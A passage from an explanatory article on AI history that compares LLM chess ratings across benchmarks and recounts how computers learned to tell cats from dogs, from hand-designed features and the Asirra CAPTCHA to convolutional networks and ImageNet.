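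Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, began with a much weaker opponent, a program that picks its moves at random, and had more than 50 models play 30 games each against it. A model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of the legal moves, or move. It lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid reply, or used ten conversation turns without moving. Reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, won 45.4% of their games on average. The others won 0.7% of theirs and lost 71.9% by failing to follow the instructions. Only o3, at medium effort (a setting for how much the model reasons), won all 30.

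The strongest models then played Dragon, an engine with adjustable strength. At low effort, o3 earned a rating of 758, slightly above the average player's rating on Chess.com.

Later tests found similar weaknesses. In Liu, He and colleagues' *ChessArena* (2026), 13 models played more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to random play. *ChessBench* (2026), an analysis that Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote in July from the tables of the benchmark of the same name, gives the top rating, 1,149, to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark also scores how well models follow the rules, by multiplying the share of a model's moves that are legal by the share of its games with no illegal move. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has the best score, 0.915. Since neither share can exceed 1, at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which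 scored 0.81, the limit is 19%.

Giving one of the Claude Opus models a list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. The analysis concludes that LLMs fail to keep an adequate internal model of the board. This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, as the analysis partly acknowledges. A player can know where every piece stands and still miss that a move would expose the king, so the result may show only that the model was bad at working out which moves are legal.

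The newest models play better than this. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an unsigned online leaderboard that runs up to November 2026, uses the rating scale of Lichess, a free chess website. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the LLMs with 2,243, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 1,996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,867. On the same list o3, from April 2025, has 1,334, so the best score rose by about 900 points in 19 months. Gemini's rating is based on 13 games, with a stated margin of error of 2,038 to 2,449, and GPT-6 Astra's is based on 61. The leaderboard's estimate of Gemini 4 Carbon's international rating is about 2,132, which is the level of a strong club player and 750 points below Carlsen's best.

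Illegal moves have become rare. GPT-6 Astra's first attempt at a move is legal 99.5% of the time, but if its errors are independent, it will still try at least one illegal move in about 18% of 40-move games.

Chatbots have improved just as rapidly at solving single positions. Epoch AI, a research group, generated 100 new positions for *Chess Puzzles* (2025), each with one best move according to Stockfish. When the test came out in December 2025, no leading model reached 40%. The best score has since risen to 83%, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Five human players, most of them strong club players or better, each tried about 20 of the puzzles, and the top two got 75%. Their sample was somewhat harder than the full set, so the best model and the best of these people may be about level. Playing a full game is harder than solving a puzzle, because a player has to make about 40 good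 moves in a row without a serious mistake.

### Why the ratings disagree

Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings differ by more than 1,000 points from one test to another. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists it at 1,149 on ChessBench and, in April 2026, at 1,869 on another leaderboard. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) rated it at 2,201 in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, while testing their own chess model.

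| Source | o3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | What ties the scale to human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues | 758 (low effort) | | An engine's settings, matched to Chess.com ratings |
| Chessdom, for the Game Arena | 1,686 | | Kaggle's estimate |
| *ChessBench* | | 1,149 | The benchmark's own scale |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | 1,334 | 2,178 (high effort) | Bots with fixed ratings |
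| Bhaskar and colleagues | | 2,201 (high effort) | Engines, placed on the Lichess scale |

An Elo rating depends only on a player's results and its opponents' ratings. Kolasani and colleagues find the rating at which a model's expected score equals its actual score. A model that scores a quarter of the points against an engine rated 750 therefore gets 750 − 191 = 559. If someone later revises the engine's rating to 1,000, the model's rating for the same games rises to 809.

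The opponents' ratings are uncertain. Maia-1100 imitates people rated about 1,100, but the Lichess leaderboard sets its rating at 1,628, so losing to it is weaker evidence of poor play than its name suggests. Ratings from different groups of human players are not on the same scale either. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, which continues the tests of Kolasani and colleagues, warns against comparing Chess.com ratings with international ones.

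Ratings also can't be converted from one test to another by adding a fixed number. Bhaskar and colleagues and the Lichess leaderboard rate Gemini 3.1 Pro within 23 points of each other, but their ratings of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also at high effort, differ by almost 500 (2,071 against 1,587). GPT-5.5 comes second on ChessBench, but at high effort its Lichess rating is 378, below the 400 assigned to random moves. Test conditions probably explain some of this, since the tests differ in whether they show the model its legal moves or the earlier moves of the game, and in how they penalize illegal moves. The number of games is also small. By the error formula that Kolasani and colleagues use, the 32 games Bhaskar and colleagues played with each model leave a margin of at least 120 points either way.

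So ratings can be compared within one test if the gap is large. The rise from o3 to Gemini 4 Carbon on a single leaderboard is good evidence of progress, but the difference between o3's 758 and Gemini's 2,243 is not meaningful.

### Language models trained for chess

An LLM can play far better than any of these chatbots if someone trains it for the purpose. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) trained a small model from Meta's Llama family for about three weeks on two graphics chips. The training positions came from a collection of 15 billion, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. The model picked Stockfish's move 0.6% of the time before training and about 58% of the time afterwards. The researchers estimated its rating at 2,630 by having it play 1,000 games against Stockfish at each of several reduced strengths.

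Its prompt contained both the full position and a list of the legal moves, so the model did not have to work out where the pieces were, which chatbots struggle to do. The researchers trained a second model on the moves of each game in order, so it had to work out the position itself. It found Stockfish's move 40% of the time and was rated about 500 points lower than the first. The two training collections also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that keeping track of the board takes up much of a language model's ability.

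Queen, a model that Bhaskar and colleagues built at Princeton University and presented in October 2026, connects a small general language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. The network reads the position, and extra connections pass its internal calculations to the language model, which writes out a move and the reasons for it.

The language model first learned to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on a given line or what a bishop could capture after a certain move. It then learned to write explanations from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, after which its rating was 1,782. Seven rounds of practice followed, modelled on AlphaZero's training. Queen proposed three moves, analysed the position after each, and then trained on an explanation that another language model had put together from the three analyses.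 Stockfish filtered out bad moves. The final rating was 2,697, close to that of a typical grandmaster on Lichess and about 500 points above the best chatbot in the same test.

Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) objected that the grandmaster in Queen is the engine, because the engine network alone rates 2,987 and the language model without it rates 514. But the 514 comes from removing the network from the early version, which rated 1,782 with it. Nobody has measured how much the final Queen would lose. The 514 is also a poor measurement, since any model that lost all 32 of its games got that rating. The early model also fell to 514 when it kept the engine network but skipped the questions about the board, so the language model could not use the engine's knowledge until training taught it to read that knowledge.

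Still, Novaknown is right that Queen and chatbots are not directly comparable. Queen and the Llama model got their strength from chess engines, Queen through a network inside it and the Llama model through Stockfish's answers. A chatbot relies on whatever chess it picked up from general text and training.

The Llama result shows that a network which predicts text can play strong chess, given enough good examples and a clear view of the board, so text prediction alone does not explain the chatbots' weakness. They lack specialised training, along with the exact rules and deep search built into an engine. But an engine can only play chess, and it cannot explain in words why a move is good. Queen was meant to do both, and has only partly succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol scored explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they used chess ideas, giving Queen's 2.76 and its own 3.61. That comparison is doubtful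 because the model was marking its own work, though Bhaskar and colleagues accept that Queen sometimes finds the right move and then explains it with a tactic that is not on the board.

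## Why was telling cats from dogs so hard for computers?

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, no program could reliably tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog, which most three-year-olds can do. A chess program starts from an exact description of the position, but a program looking at a photograph starts from a grid of pixels, the tiny dots that make up the picture. Each pixel is stored as three numbers for its red, green and blue light, so a picture 300 pixels wide and 300 high is a list of 270,000 numbers. From these, the program has to work out whether there is an animal in the picture, where it is, and which part of it is an ear.

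### From pixels to animals

The species of the animal has little effect on a photograph's pixel values. Suppose a black cat on a pale sofa fills half of a black-and-white picture. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the cat's pixels are about 30 and the sofa's about 200. If a black dog with a slightly lighter coat, about 40, takes the cat's place, the pixels change by an average of only 5. If the picture instead shows a white cat (220) in the same position on a dark lawn (60), they change by an average of (190 + 140) / 2 = 165. A program that compared photographs pixel by pixel would therefore group the black cat with the black dog rather than with the white cat.

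Lighting, camera angle and pose cause the same trouble. A cloud passing over the sun changes every number in the picture. A cat can curl into a ball, stretch out or turn its back. Differences between breeds also make the task harder, because a Chihuahua is closer in size and outline to a cat than to a Saint Bernard.

Written rules about shape, like those Papert's group had planned, are reasonable for a brick or a cylinder but hard to write for a cat. A rule that cats have pointed ears fails because German shepherds have them too, Scottish Fold cats don't, and a cat facing away may not show its ears at all. The program would also have to find the ears before it could apply the rule, and that is about as hard as finding the cat. Programmers could add a rule for each exception, but people recognise cats without knowing how, so programmers have no list of rules to write down.

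### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This pattern is now known as Moravec's paradox.

He explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built a large part of the human brain for these jobs. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, and he called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". He thought reasoning feels hard because people are bad at it, while seeing feels easy because the brain does the work outside awareness. He estimated that matching the retina alone, the layer at the back of the eye that does the first stage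 of visual processing, would take about a billion calculations a second. A desktop computer of 1988 could do a few million.

The evolutionary explanation is hard to test, and a simpler one covers the same cases. People invented chess and wrote down its rules, so programmers could give a computer the whole problem, but nobody had written down rules for seeing. Both explanations could be true, and both suggest that a program would have to learn about cats from something other than a programmer's description.

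### Measurements by hand, weights by training

In the 1990s and 2000s, most vision researchers chose what to measure in a picture, then trained a classifier on labelled examples to learn how much each measurement should count. They designed these measurements, known as features, to be unaffected by changes that don't matter.

Six neighbouring pixels across an edge might have brightness values of 200, 200, 200, 40, 40, 40. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 160, 0, 0, and the 160 marks the edge. In half the light, the pixels are 100, 100, 100, 20, 20, 20 and the differences are 0, 0, 80, 0, 0. If the program divides each difference by the total, it gets 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 both times, so the change in lighting no longer affects the result. In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs applied this idea to whole pictures to find pedestrians. Their program cut the picture into small squares, added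 up how strongly the edges in each square ran in each of nine directions, and rescaled the totals by those of neighbouring squares. An edge that moves by a pixel or two usually stays in the same square, so small shifts also have little effect.

Other features described colour, for instance by counting the pixels in each colour range. Texture features counted how often small patterns such as stripes or tufts appeared.

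A popular classifier for these features was the support-vector machine (SVM), which Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik of Bell Laboratories published in its standard form in 1995. Suppose a program measures only two things in each photo, the amount of fine texture and the amount of green. Each training photo is then a point on a graph, and the classifier is a line with the cats on one side and the dogs on the other. Many lines might separate them, and the SVM picks the one with the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. A line that passes close to some training photos will probably put similar new photos on the wrong side. If the groups overlap, the SVM allows some errors but penalizes them. The arithmetic is the same with thousands of features, and a technique called the kernel allows curved boundaries.

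This worked well where the pictures varied in only a few ways. MNIST digits are small, centred and on a blank background. A plain SVM misread about 1.4% of them without special features, and in 2002 Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf got the error down to 0.56% by also training on copies of the digits shifted by a pixel or two. It also worked well on faces. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones built a face detector that compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, such as the strip across the eyes, which is usually darker than the cheeks below it. Training chose about 6,000 useful comparisons from more than 160,000 candidates. The detector discarded most parts of a picture after the first few comparisons, so an ordinary computer could search 15 pictures a second. But it relied on the eyes being above the cheeks, and worked best on people facing the camera.

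Some of the progress on other objects was less than it seemed. In 2008 neuroscientists at MIT tested a crude program that measured only the position and direction of edges. They intended it as a baseline that would do badly, but on Caltech-101, a popular benchmark of photographs in 101 categories, it matched or beat five of the best systems. The researchers suspected that the photographs in such tests varied too little. When they made their own test with only two categories, cars and planes, but varied the position, size and angle of the objects, the program's accuracy fell almost to chance.

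### Twelve photographs

Pictures of pets vary in all these ways, and Microsoft researchers saw that this variation could be useful in a CAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA is a website puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as those that spammers use to open email accounts by the thousand. The name, coined in 2000, stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart" and refers to the test that Turing proposed in 1950.

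Most early CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters. Programs learned to read some of these about 92% of the time, according to *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs* (Hernandez-Castro, Ribagorda and Saez, 2009). Oli Warner's KittenAuth instead showed nine pictures of animals and asked for the three kittens, but it had fewer than 100 pictures, so an attacker could label every one by hand.

Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007), in *Asirra*, solved that problem by partnering with Petfinder, a website that finds homes for stray animals. Petfinder had over three million photographs that volunteers at animal shelters had already sorted into cats and dogs, and it added nearly 10,000 a day. Asirra (Animal Species Image Recognition for Restricting Access) showed a visitor 12 of these photographs and asked the visitor to pick out all the cats. In return for Petfinder's photographs, Asirra gave each one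 a link for adopting the animal.

People solved the 12-photo challenge 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds, according to Elson and colleagues. That figure probably allows for a second try. A patent by the same team, Microsoft's *Human performance in human interactive proofs using partial credit*, reports that 2.8% of people failed two challenges in a row, and that a more forgiving scoring rule cut this to 0.4%, which would leave 99.6%. If the two tries are independent, the 2.8% figure implies that about 17% of people failed any one challenge. To get all 12 photos right the other 83% of the time, a person has to classify about 98.5% of photos correctly.

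A program's chance of passing is its accuracy on one photo raised to the 12th power. Blind guessing gives 0.5^12, or 1 in 4,096. The team's own classifier, which counted colours, was right on 56.9% of photos. After surveying the literature and vision experts at Microsoft Research, the team wrote that anything better than 60% would be difficult "without a significant advance in the state of the art". The description of the photographs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, calls the survey an informal poll. At 60%, a program would pass one challenge in 459.

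### Where 1 in 54,000 came from

Elson and colleagues nevertheless expected computers to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing the test, barring a major advance in machine vision. Blind guessing would correctly label a single set of 12 photos about 13 times as often, so the estimate can't be for one set. It probably includes two scoring rules that the team had invented, since applying them gives nearly the same number.

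One rule was partial credit. A visitor who got 11 photos right could try again, and would pass with 11 or 12 right the second time. If a is the chance of getting all 12 right and b the chance of getting exactly 11, then

average number of challenges per pass = (1 + b) / (a + b × (a + b))

For blind guessing, a is 1/4,096 and b is 12/4,096, which gives 3,957 challenges, as in the patent. A program that is right on 60% of photos needs 404 challenges instead of 459.

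*Counteracting random guess attacks against human interactive proofs with token buckets* (Elson, Howell and Douceur, 2009) introduced a rule that made the test harder for programs to pass. Each visitor starts with, say, 100 tokens. Each answer uses one token, and a correct answer adds five. A program that is nearly always wrong soon runs out. The website then rejects even a correct answer but still adds the five tokens, so the program has to be right again within the next five tries to pass. If it is right once in N tries, its chance of being right again in time is about 5/N, so it passes about once in N²/5 tries, or once in 3.4 million for blind guessing.

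With a refill of three and the 404 from partial credit, the odds are 3 in 404², or about 1 in 54,400. A refill of five would give about 1 in 33,000, so the match with the published figure depends on a guess about the refill. But the match is close enough to suggest that figure was based on the experts' 60%.

### Golle's attack

The ASIRRA CAPTCHA's security lasted about five months. In March 2008, *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) described a classifier that labeled 82.7% of the photos correctly. Each challenge had 12 photos, so the classifier would pass about one challenge in ten (0.827^12 ≈ 0.10).

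Philippe Golle collected 13,000 photos from the Asirra website and trained one classifier on their colours and another on their textures. For colour, he divided each photo into a grid and recorded whether each square contained any pixels in each range of colours. A support vector machine (SVM) trained on 8,000 photos described this way was right 77.1% of the time. The Asirra team had counted the pixels of each colour, and Golle thought recording only whether a colour was present worked better partly because it depended less on the size of the animal in the picture. For texture, he measured how closely each photo matched each of a set of tiles five pixels square, and an SVM trained on these measurements was right 80.4% of the time. Combining the two SVMs raised accuracy to 82.7%.

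None of this was a major advance. SVMs were more than ten years old, and colour and texture were standard features. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues call the approach "rather conventional", but credit it with advancing the state of the art on cats and dogs. The experts had probably judged the difficulty from results on other tasks, because few people had trained a classifier on thousands of labelled pet photos before Asirra gave researchers the photos and a reason to try.

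By the formula above, partial credit would let Golle's program pass about one in 6.5 challenges instead of one in ten. In the conference version of his paper, Golle recommended dropping partial credit but thought that the token rule, with suitable settings, could keep Asirra usable.

### Telling them apart without looking

Hernandez-Castro and colleagues then attacked Asirra without examining the pictures. They took about 25,000 photos that the Asirra team had released for research and computed simple statistics of the files, such as their size and how evenly the byte values were spread. Their simplest classifier labeled any file larger than 32,137 bytes a dog and any other file a cat, and it was right 57.8% of the time. Making all the files the same size would not have solved the problem, since a classifier using only the other statistics was still right 56.9% of the time.

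One possible reason dog photos had larger files is that people photographed dogs more often on grass and cats more often indoors, since the JPEG format stores a plain surface in fewer bytes than a detailed one. A rule based only on file size did slightly better than the Asirra team's colour classifier, so a score a little above 50% is no evidence that a program can recognise a cat. Some of Golle's 82.7% may also have come from the background, because his features covered the whole photo.

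### The Oxford pets study

The last strong result from hand-designed features did depend on the animal. In 2012 *Cats and Dogs*, by Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, introduced 7,349 photos of 12 cat breeds and 25 dog breeds. People had marked the head and outlined the body in each.

The researchers, at Oxford and a university in Hyderabad, began with the best shape detector of the time, the deformable part model. It describes an object as one large template joined to eight smaller ones by imaginary springs. Each template is a pattern of edge directions like Dalal and Triggs's. The detector slides the templates over the picture and looks for the arrangement that best fits the edges with the least stretching of the springs. The springs allow some bending, but far less than a cat is capable of. Detectors are scored by average precision, which is high when they find every object with few false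 alarms. In a standard 2011 contest, the model scored 54% for bicycles, 31.7% for cats and 22.1% for dogs.

So the team stopped looking for whole bodies and looked for faces, which keep their shape. They trained one detector on cat faces and another on dog faces, ran both on each photo, and gave each detector's best score to an SVM. The program was right on 94.2% of the test photos in their own collection. They had chosen those photos for good light and a centred animal, so Asirra's photos were a harder test. Without any training on Asirra, the program was right on 92.9% of 24,990 Asirra photos.

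| Method | Right on one photo | Chance of passing 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 50% | 1 in 4,096 |
| File size alone | 57.8% | 1 in 720 |
| The experts' expected limit | 60% | 1 in 459 |
| Golle, colour and texture | 82.7% | 10% |
| Parkhi and colleagues, faces | 92.9% | 41% |
| People (estimated from the rejection rates) | about 98.5% | 83% |

The team also tried telling cats from dogs by their fur. The program reduced each photo to counts of 4,000 small patterns, and an SVM trained on these counts was right on 82.6% of the Oxford photos, almost the same as Golle's score on Asirra. Counting the patterns on the head and body separately from the background raised this to 87.8%. Combining the fur and face scores raised accuracy to about 95%, less than a percentage point above faces alone.

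Naming the breed was much harder. Using both the face and the fur, the program picked the right breed out of 37 about 59% of the time when given a hand-drawn outline of the animal, and about 57% when it had to find the outline itself. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The program recognised 91% of the Samoyeds, which are large, white and fluffy, but only 4% of the American pit bull terriers.

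The 92.9% result also depended on a lot of human work. People had worked out that bodies were too flexible but faces were not, marked the heads in the photos, and chosen the edge features and the number of patterns to count. Little of this would help a program tell a chair from a table. Most of the work could be avoided if a program learned its own features from labelled photos, as neural networks were beginning to do in 2012.

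## How did image classification become routine?

The networks that learned their own features were convolutional neural networks. Banks used such networks to read cheques in the 1990s, but it took another 15 years to make them work well on ordinary photographs. By early 2014, one of them could tell cats from dogs about as well as people can.

### Filters that slide over a picture

A convolutional network starts with filters, which are small grids of numbers. The program lays a filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel by the number lying on it, and adds up the results. Suppose a filter three squares wide and three high has +1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right. On a patch whose columns have brightness 200, 200 and 40, the sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 40 = 480. On a plain patch or a horizontal edge, the left and right columns are the same, so the sum is 0.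 This filter therefore detects vertical edges. The program slides it across the whole picture and records the sum at each position, producing a feature map that shows where the vertical edges are.

A layer has many filters, and each makes its own map. The program then shrinks the maps, for instance by averaging each square of four numbers, because the exact position of an edge rarely matters. The filters of the next layer slide over all the shrunken maps together, so one of them can detect corners by responding wherever a vertical edge meets a horizontal one. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, give the digit 7 as an example. If a picture has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke lower down, it is a 7, whatever their exact positions. In a deeper network for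 photographs, later filters tend to respond to patterns such as fur, then to parts such as eyes, and finally to whole faces. The last layers turn these responses into a score for each category.

Nobody writes the numbers in the filters. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The program compares its scores with the right answer and works out, for every number in the network, how much the error would rise if that number were slightly larger. It does this from the last layer back to the first, using backpropagation, the method that had revived interest in neural networks in the 1980s. Then it changes each number:

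new value = old value − step size × slope

The slope is the rise in error per unit increase in a number in the filter. Since a filter works at every position in the picture, the program adds up the slopes from all the positions. If the number is 0.50, its total slope is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, the new value is 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48.

Using the same filter across the whole image also means there is less to learn. LeNet-5, the network that LeCun's group at AT&T built for reading characters, takes in a 32-by-32-pixel image. Its first layer has six 5-by-5 filters, each with one extra constant, so it has only 6 × 26 = 156 numbers to learn. The filters produce six 28-by-28 maps, or 4,704 values in total. If each value had its own connection to every pixel, the layer would need about 4.8 million numbers and far more training examples to set them.

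Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan had already built a network with alternating layers of this kind around 1980. He took the idea from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found cells in the brains of cats that respond to edges in one small part of the view. But he had no good way to train all the layers towards the right answers, which Yann LeCun's group later did with backpropagation. The company NCR built LeNet-5 into its cheque-reading machines. The 1998 paper reports that they read several million cheques a day in its summary, but millions a month in its introduction.

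### Too few pictures, too little computing

For handwritten digits, 60,000 examples cover most of the ways people write them. Photographs vary far more, and until about 2009 most labelled collections held no more than tens of thousands. Training was also slow on the computers of the time. On digits, convolutional networks beat every other method in LeCun's 1998 comparison, but an SVM had caught up by 2002, so vision researchers had little reason to switch to them.

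Many computer vision researchers also disliked neural networks. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, recall that around 2012 the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that a neural network offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They think researchers had been wrong since the 1980s to conclude that networks with many layers were too difficult to train. In their view, the networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

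### Building ImageNet

The data came from ImageNet, a project Fei-Fei Li started at Princeton and took with her to Stanford in 2009. She wanted pictures for most English nouns. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, she worked on the project for more than two years even though colleagues discouraged her, and it strained her research budget.

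Her group took the nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so that a whippet comes under dogs and dogs under animals. They typed each noun into several image search engines. To get more pictures, they added the broader word ("whippet dog") and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Then they hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check whether each picture matched its noun.

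Several people voted on each picture, with more votes for categories that were harder to recognize. Almost anyone can confirm a cat, but a Burmese cat might need five votes. The ImageNet team first had at least ten people judge a sample of pictures from each category to estimate how many matching votes were enough, then collected votes on each remaining picture until it had that many. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, report that 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labeled in a check of 80 categories. By August 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories.

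From 2010 the group ran a yearly contest on 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million labelled pictures for training and at least 100,000 for the test. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, bringing the total number of breeds to about 120. Entrants submitted their programs' guesses, and the organisers scored them against labels that they kept secret after the first year. Each picture had one official label but might show several things, so a program could give five guesses per picture. The official score was the top-5 error, the share of pictures for which none of the five guesses matched the label.

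### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. Their network, which others later named AlexNet, had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 60 million parameters learned in training.

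Krizhevsky trained the network on two graphics processors, chips that were designed for video games and do many simple calculations at once. Each training run took five to six days. The network was too big for the memory of one chip, so he put half of the filters on each, and the halves exchanged results only at certain layers.

A change to the units made AlexNet faster to train. Units in older networks passed their totals through a curve that flattens out at both ends. The slope of the usual curve is only about 0.01 at a total of 3, so hardly any correction gets back through the unit. AlexNet's units passed on positive totals unchanged and turned all others into 0, which keeps the slope at 1 for any positive total. In a test on a smaller network, this change reduced the training needed to reach a given error by five-sixths.

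The bigger danger was that the network would memorise its training pictures. Each label, one of 1,000, gave about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels gave about 12 million bits for setting the network's 60 million parameters. The Toronto group dealt with this partly by making more pictures. They cut 224 × 224 pixel patches out of 256 × 256 pixel pictures and also used each patch's mirror image, which allowed 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of every picture.

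They also used dropout, a technique that Hinton's group had just developed. For each training picture, the program switched off a random half of the units in two of the last three layers. This trained each unit to be useful without depending on any particular other unit. During testing, the program kept all these units on and halved their outputs to compensate.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) and many other accounts give AlexNet's error as 16.4%. That is the combined result of five networks trained only on the contest's pictures. The group reached 15.3% by adding two networks that had first trained on the whole of ImageNet, which then had about 15 million pictures. Both error rates were far lower than the runner-up's. In the following years nearly all the entrants used neural networks, and in 2013 Google used a network similar to AlexNet to let people search their own unlabelled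 photos for terms such as "dog".

### Google's cat detector

A few months before AlexNet, another network made the newspapers because it had learned to detect cats without anyone telling it what a cat was. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, took one unlabelled frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network on them for three days, using 1,000 computers with 16,000 processor cores. The network had to turn each frame into a more compact description and then rebuild the frame from it, with a penalty for using many units at once. This pushes the units towards patterns that recur often, such as cats, which are common in YouTube videos.

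Afterwards the researchers looked for a unit that responded to cats. They showed the network 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, and the best unit separated them with 74.8% accuracy. A program that always answered "no cat" would have scored 64.8%. So the unit did detect cats, but weakly, and the researchers needed labelled pictures to find it. The other pictures were a random mixture, so the test barely measured whether the unit could tell cats from dogs.

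The group then trained the same network with labels to sort pictures into all 22,000 ImageNet categories. It got 15.8% right, against 9.3% for the best earlier system. Without the unlabelled stage it got 13.6%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the large network and the labels. For the next few years the most successful image classifiers learned from labels, as AlexNet did. Unlike AlexNet, Google's network was not strictly convolutional, because each part of the picture had its own filters.

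### Back to cats and dogs

In the autumn of 2013 Kaggle opened a contest on photographs from Asirra, Microsoft's pet CAPTCHA. It had 25,000 labelled photographs for training and 12,500 for testing, according to *Image classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a teaching notebook. BigDATAwire (2013) reported that first prize was a $76 donation to an animal charity. It still listed Golle's 82.7% accuracy as the state of the art, although the Oxford pets study had already reached 92.9%.

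KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014) reports that Pierre Sermanet, a former student of LeCun's, won the competition with 98.9% accuracy. A program with that accuracy passes Asirra's 12-photo challenge about 88% of the time (0.989^12 ≈ 0.88), compared with an estimated 83% for people. Microsoft closed Asirra later that year.

The 25,000 photographs would not have been enough to train a network of AlexNet's size well from scratch, and the leading entrants did not try. Sermanet was the main author of OverFeat, a network that a group at New York University had trained on ImageNet and released. A group at Berkeley had released a similar one. FastML's *Yesterday a kaggler, today a kaggle master* explains how its author's team reused both networks to finish eighth out of 215. The last layer of such a network scores the 1,000 ImageNet categories, which are of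 no use here. The layer before it produces a list of numbers that describes the picture by the features the network has learned to detect. The team ran each pet photo through the network, kept this list, and trained simple classifiers on the lists to tell cats from dogs. This was Golle's procedure, except that the features came from training on ImageNet instead of from a person.

Such reuse soon took very little work. In Microsoft's *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition*, a ready-made network described the 25,000 photographs in 22 minutes and 48 seconds, and the classifier then trained in 36 seconds. It correctly classified 98.9% of the photographs the author had held back, which were not the contest's test photographs.

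This method suited cats and dogs because the contest's training pictures included more than 87,000 labelled pictures of dogs, covering 120 breeds with at least 732 pictures of each. Reusing a network works less well when the new pictures look nothing like the old ones.

### "Better than human"

On ImageNet itself the error kept falling:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
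| 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

In February 2015 a Microsoft team announced an error of 4.94%, below the 5.1% that Russakovsky and colleagues had reported for a person. ResNet, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits with being the first to beat the human figure, came ten months later. The February paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), has "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its title. But it cautions that the result does not show that machine vision is better than human vision in general, since machines still got everyday objects wrong that any person would recognise.

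The human figure came largely from Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He describes in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* how he practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 test pictures, choosing five of the 1,000 categories for each with the help of 13 example photographs per category. His error was 5.1%, and GoogLeNet's on the same pictures was 6.8%. A second person, who had practised on only 100 pictures, had an error of 12.0% on 258 test pictures.

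Karpathy's 5.1% is about 76 mistakes, so the margin of error is roughly 1.1 points either way and 4.94% was effectively a tie with him. ResNet's 3.57% was clearly better than Karpathy's result, though perhaps not better than people in general could do. Russakovsky and colleagues looked at 204 pictures that both people had labelled and counted a picture as right if either person got it. The error fell to 2.4%, or five pictures. That is weak evidence, but it suggests that a pair of trained people would have stayed ahead of the machines for another year or two.

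Karpathy and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes. About 37% of Karpathy's came from fine distinctions, such as which breed of dog or species of monkey a picture showed, and 24% from forgetting that a category was on the list. GoogLeNet seldom made such mistakes, but it failed on small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and drawings, toys and statues, which gave Karpathy hardly any trouble. The categories included 120 breeds of dog, so a good score depended on knowing the categories at least as much as on seeing well.

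### Wrong labels

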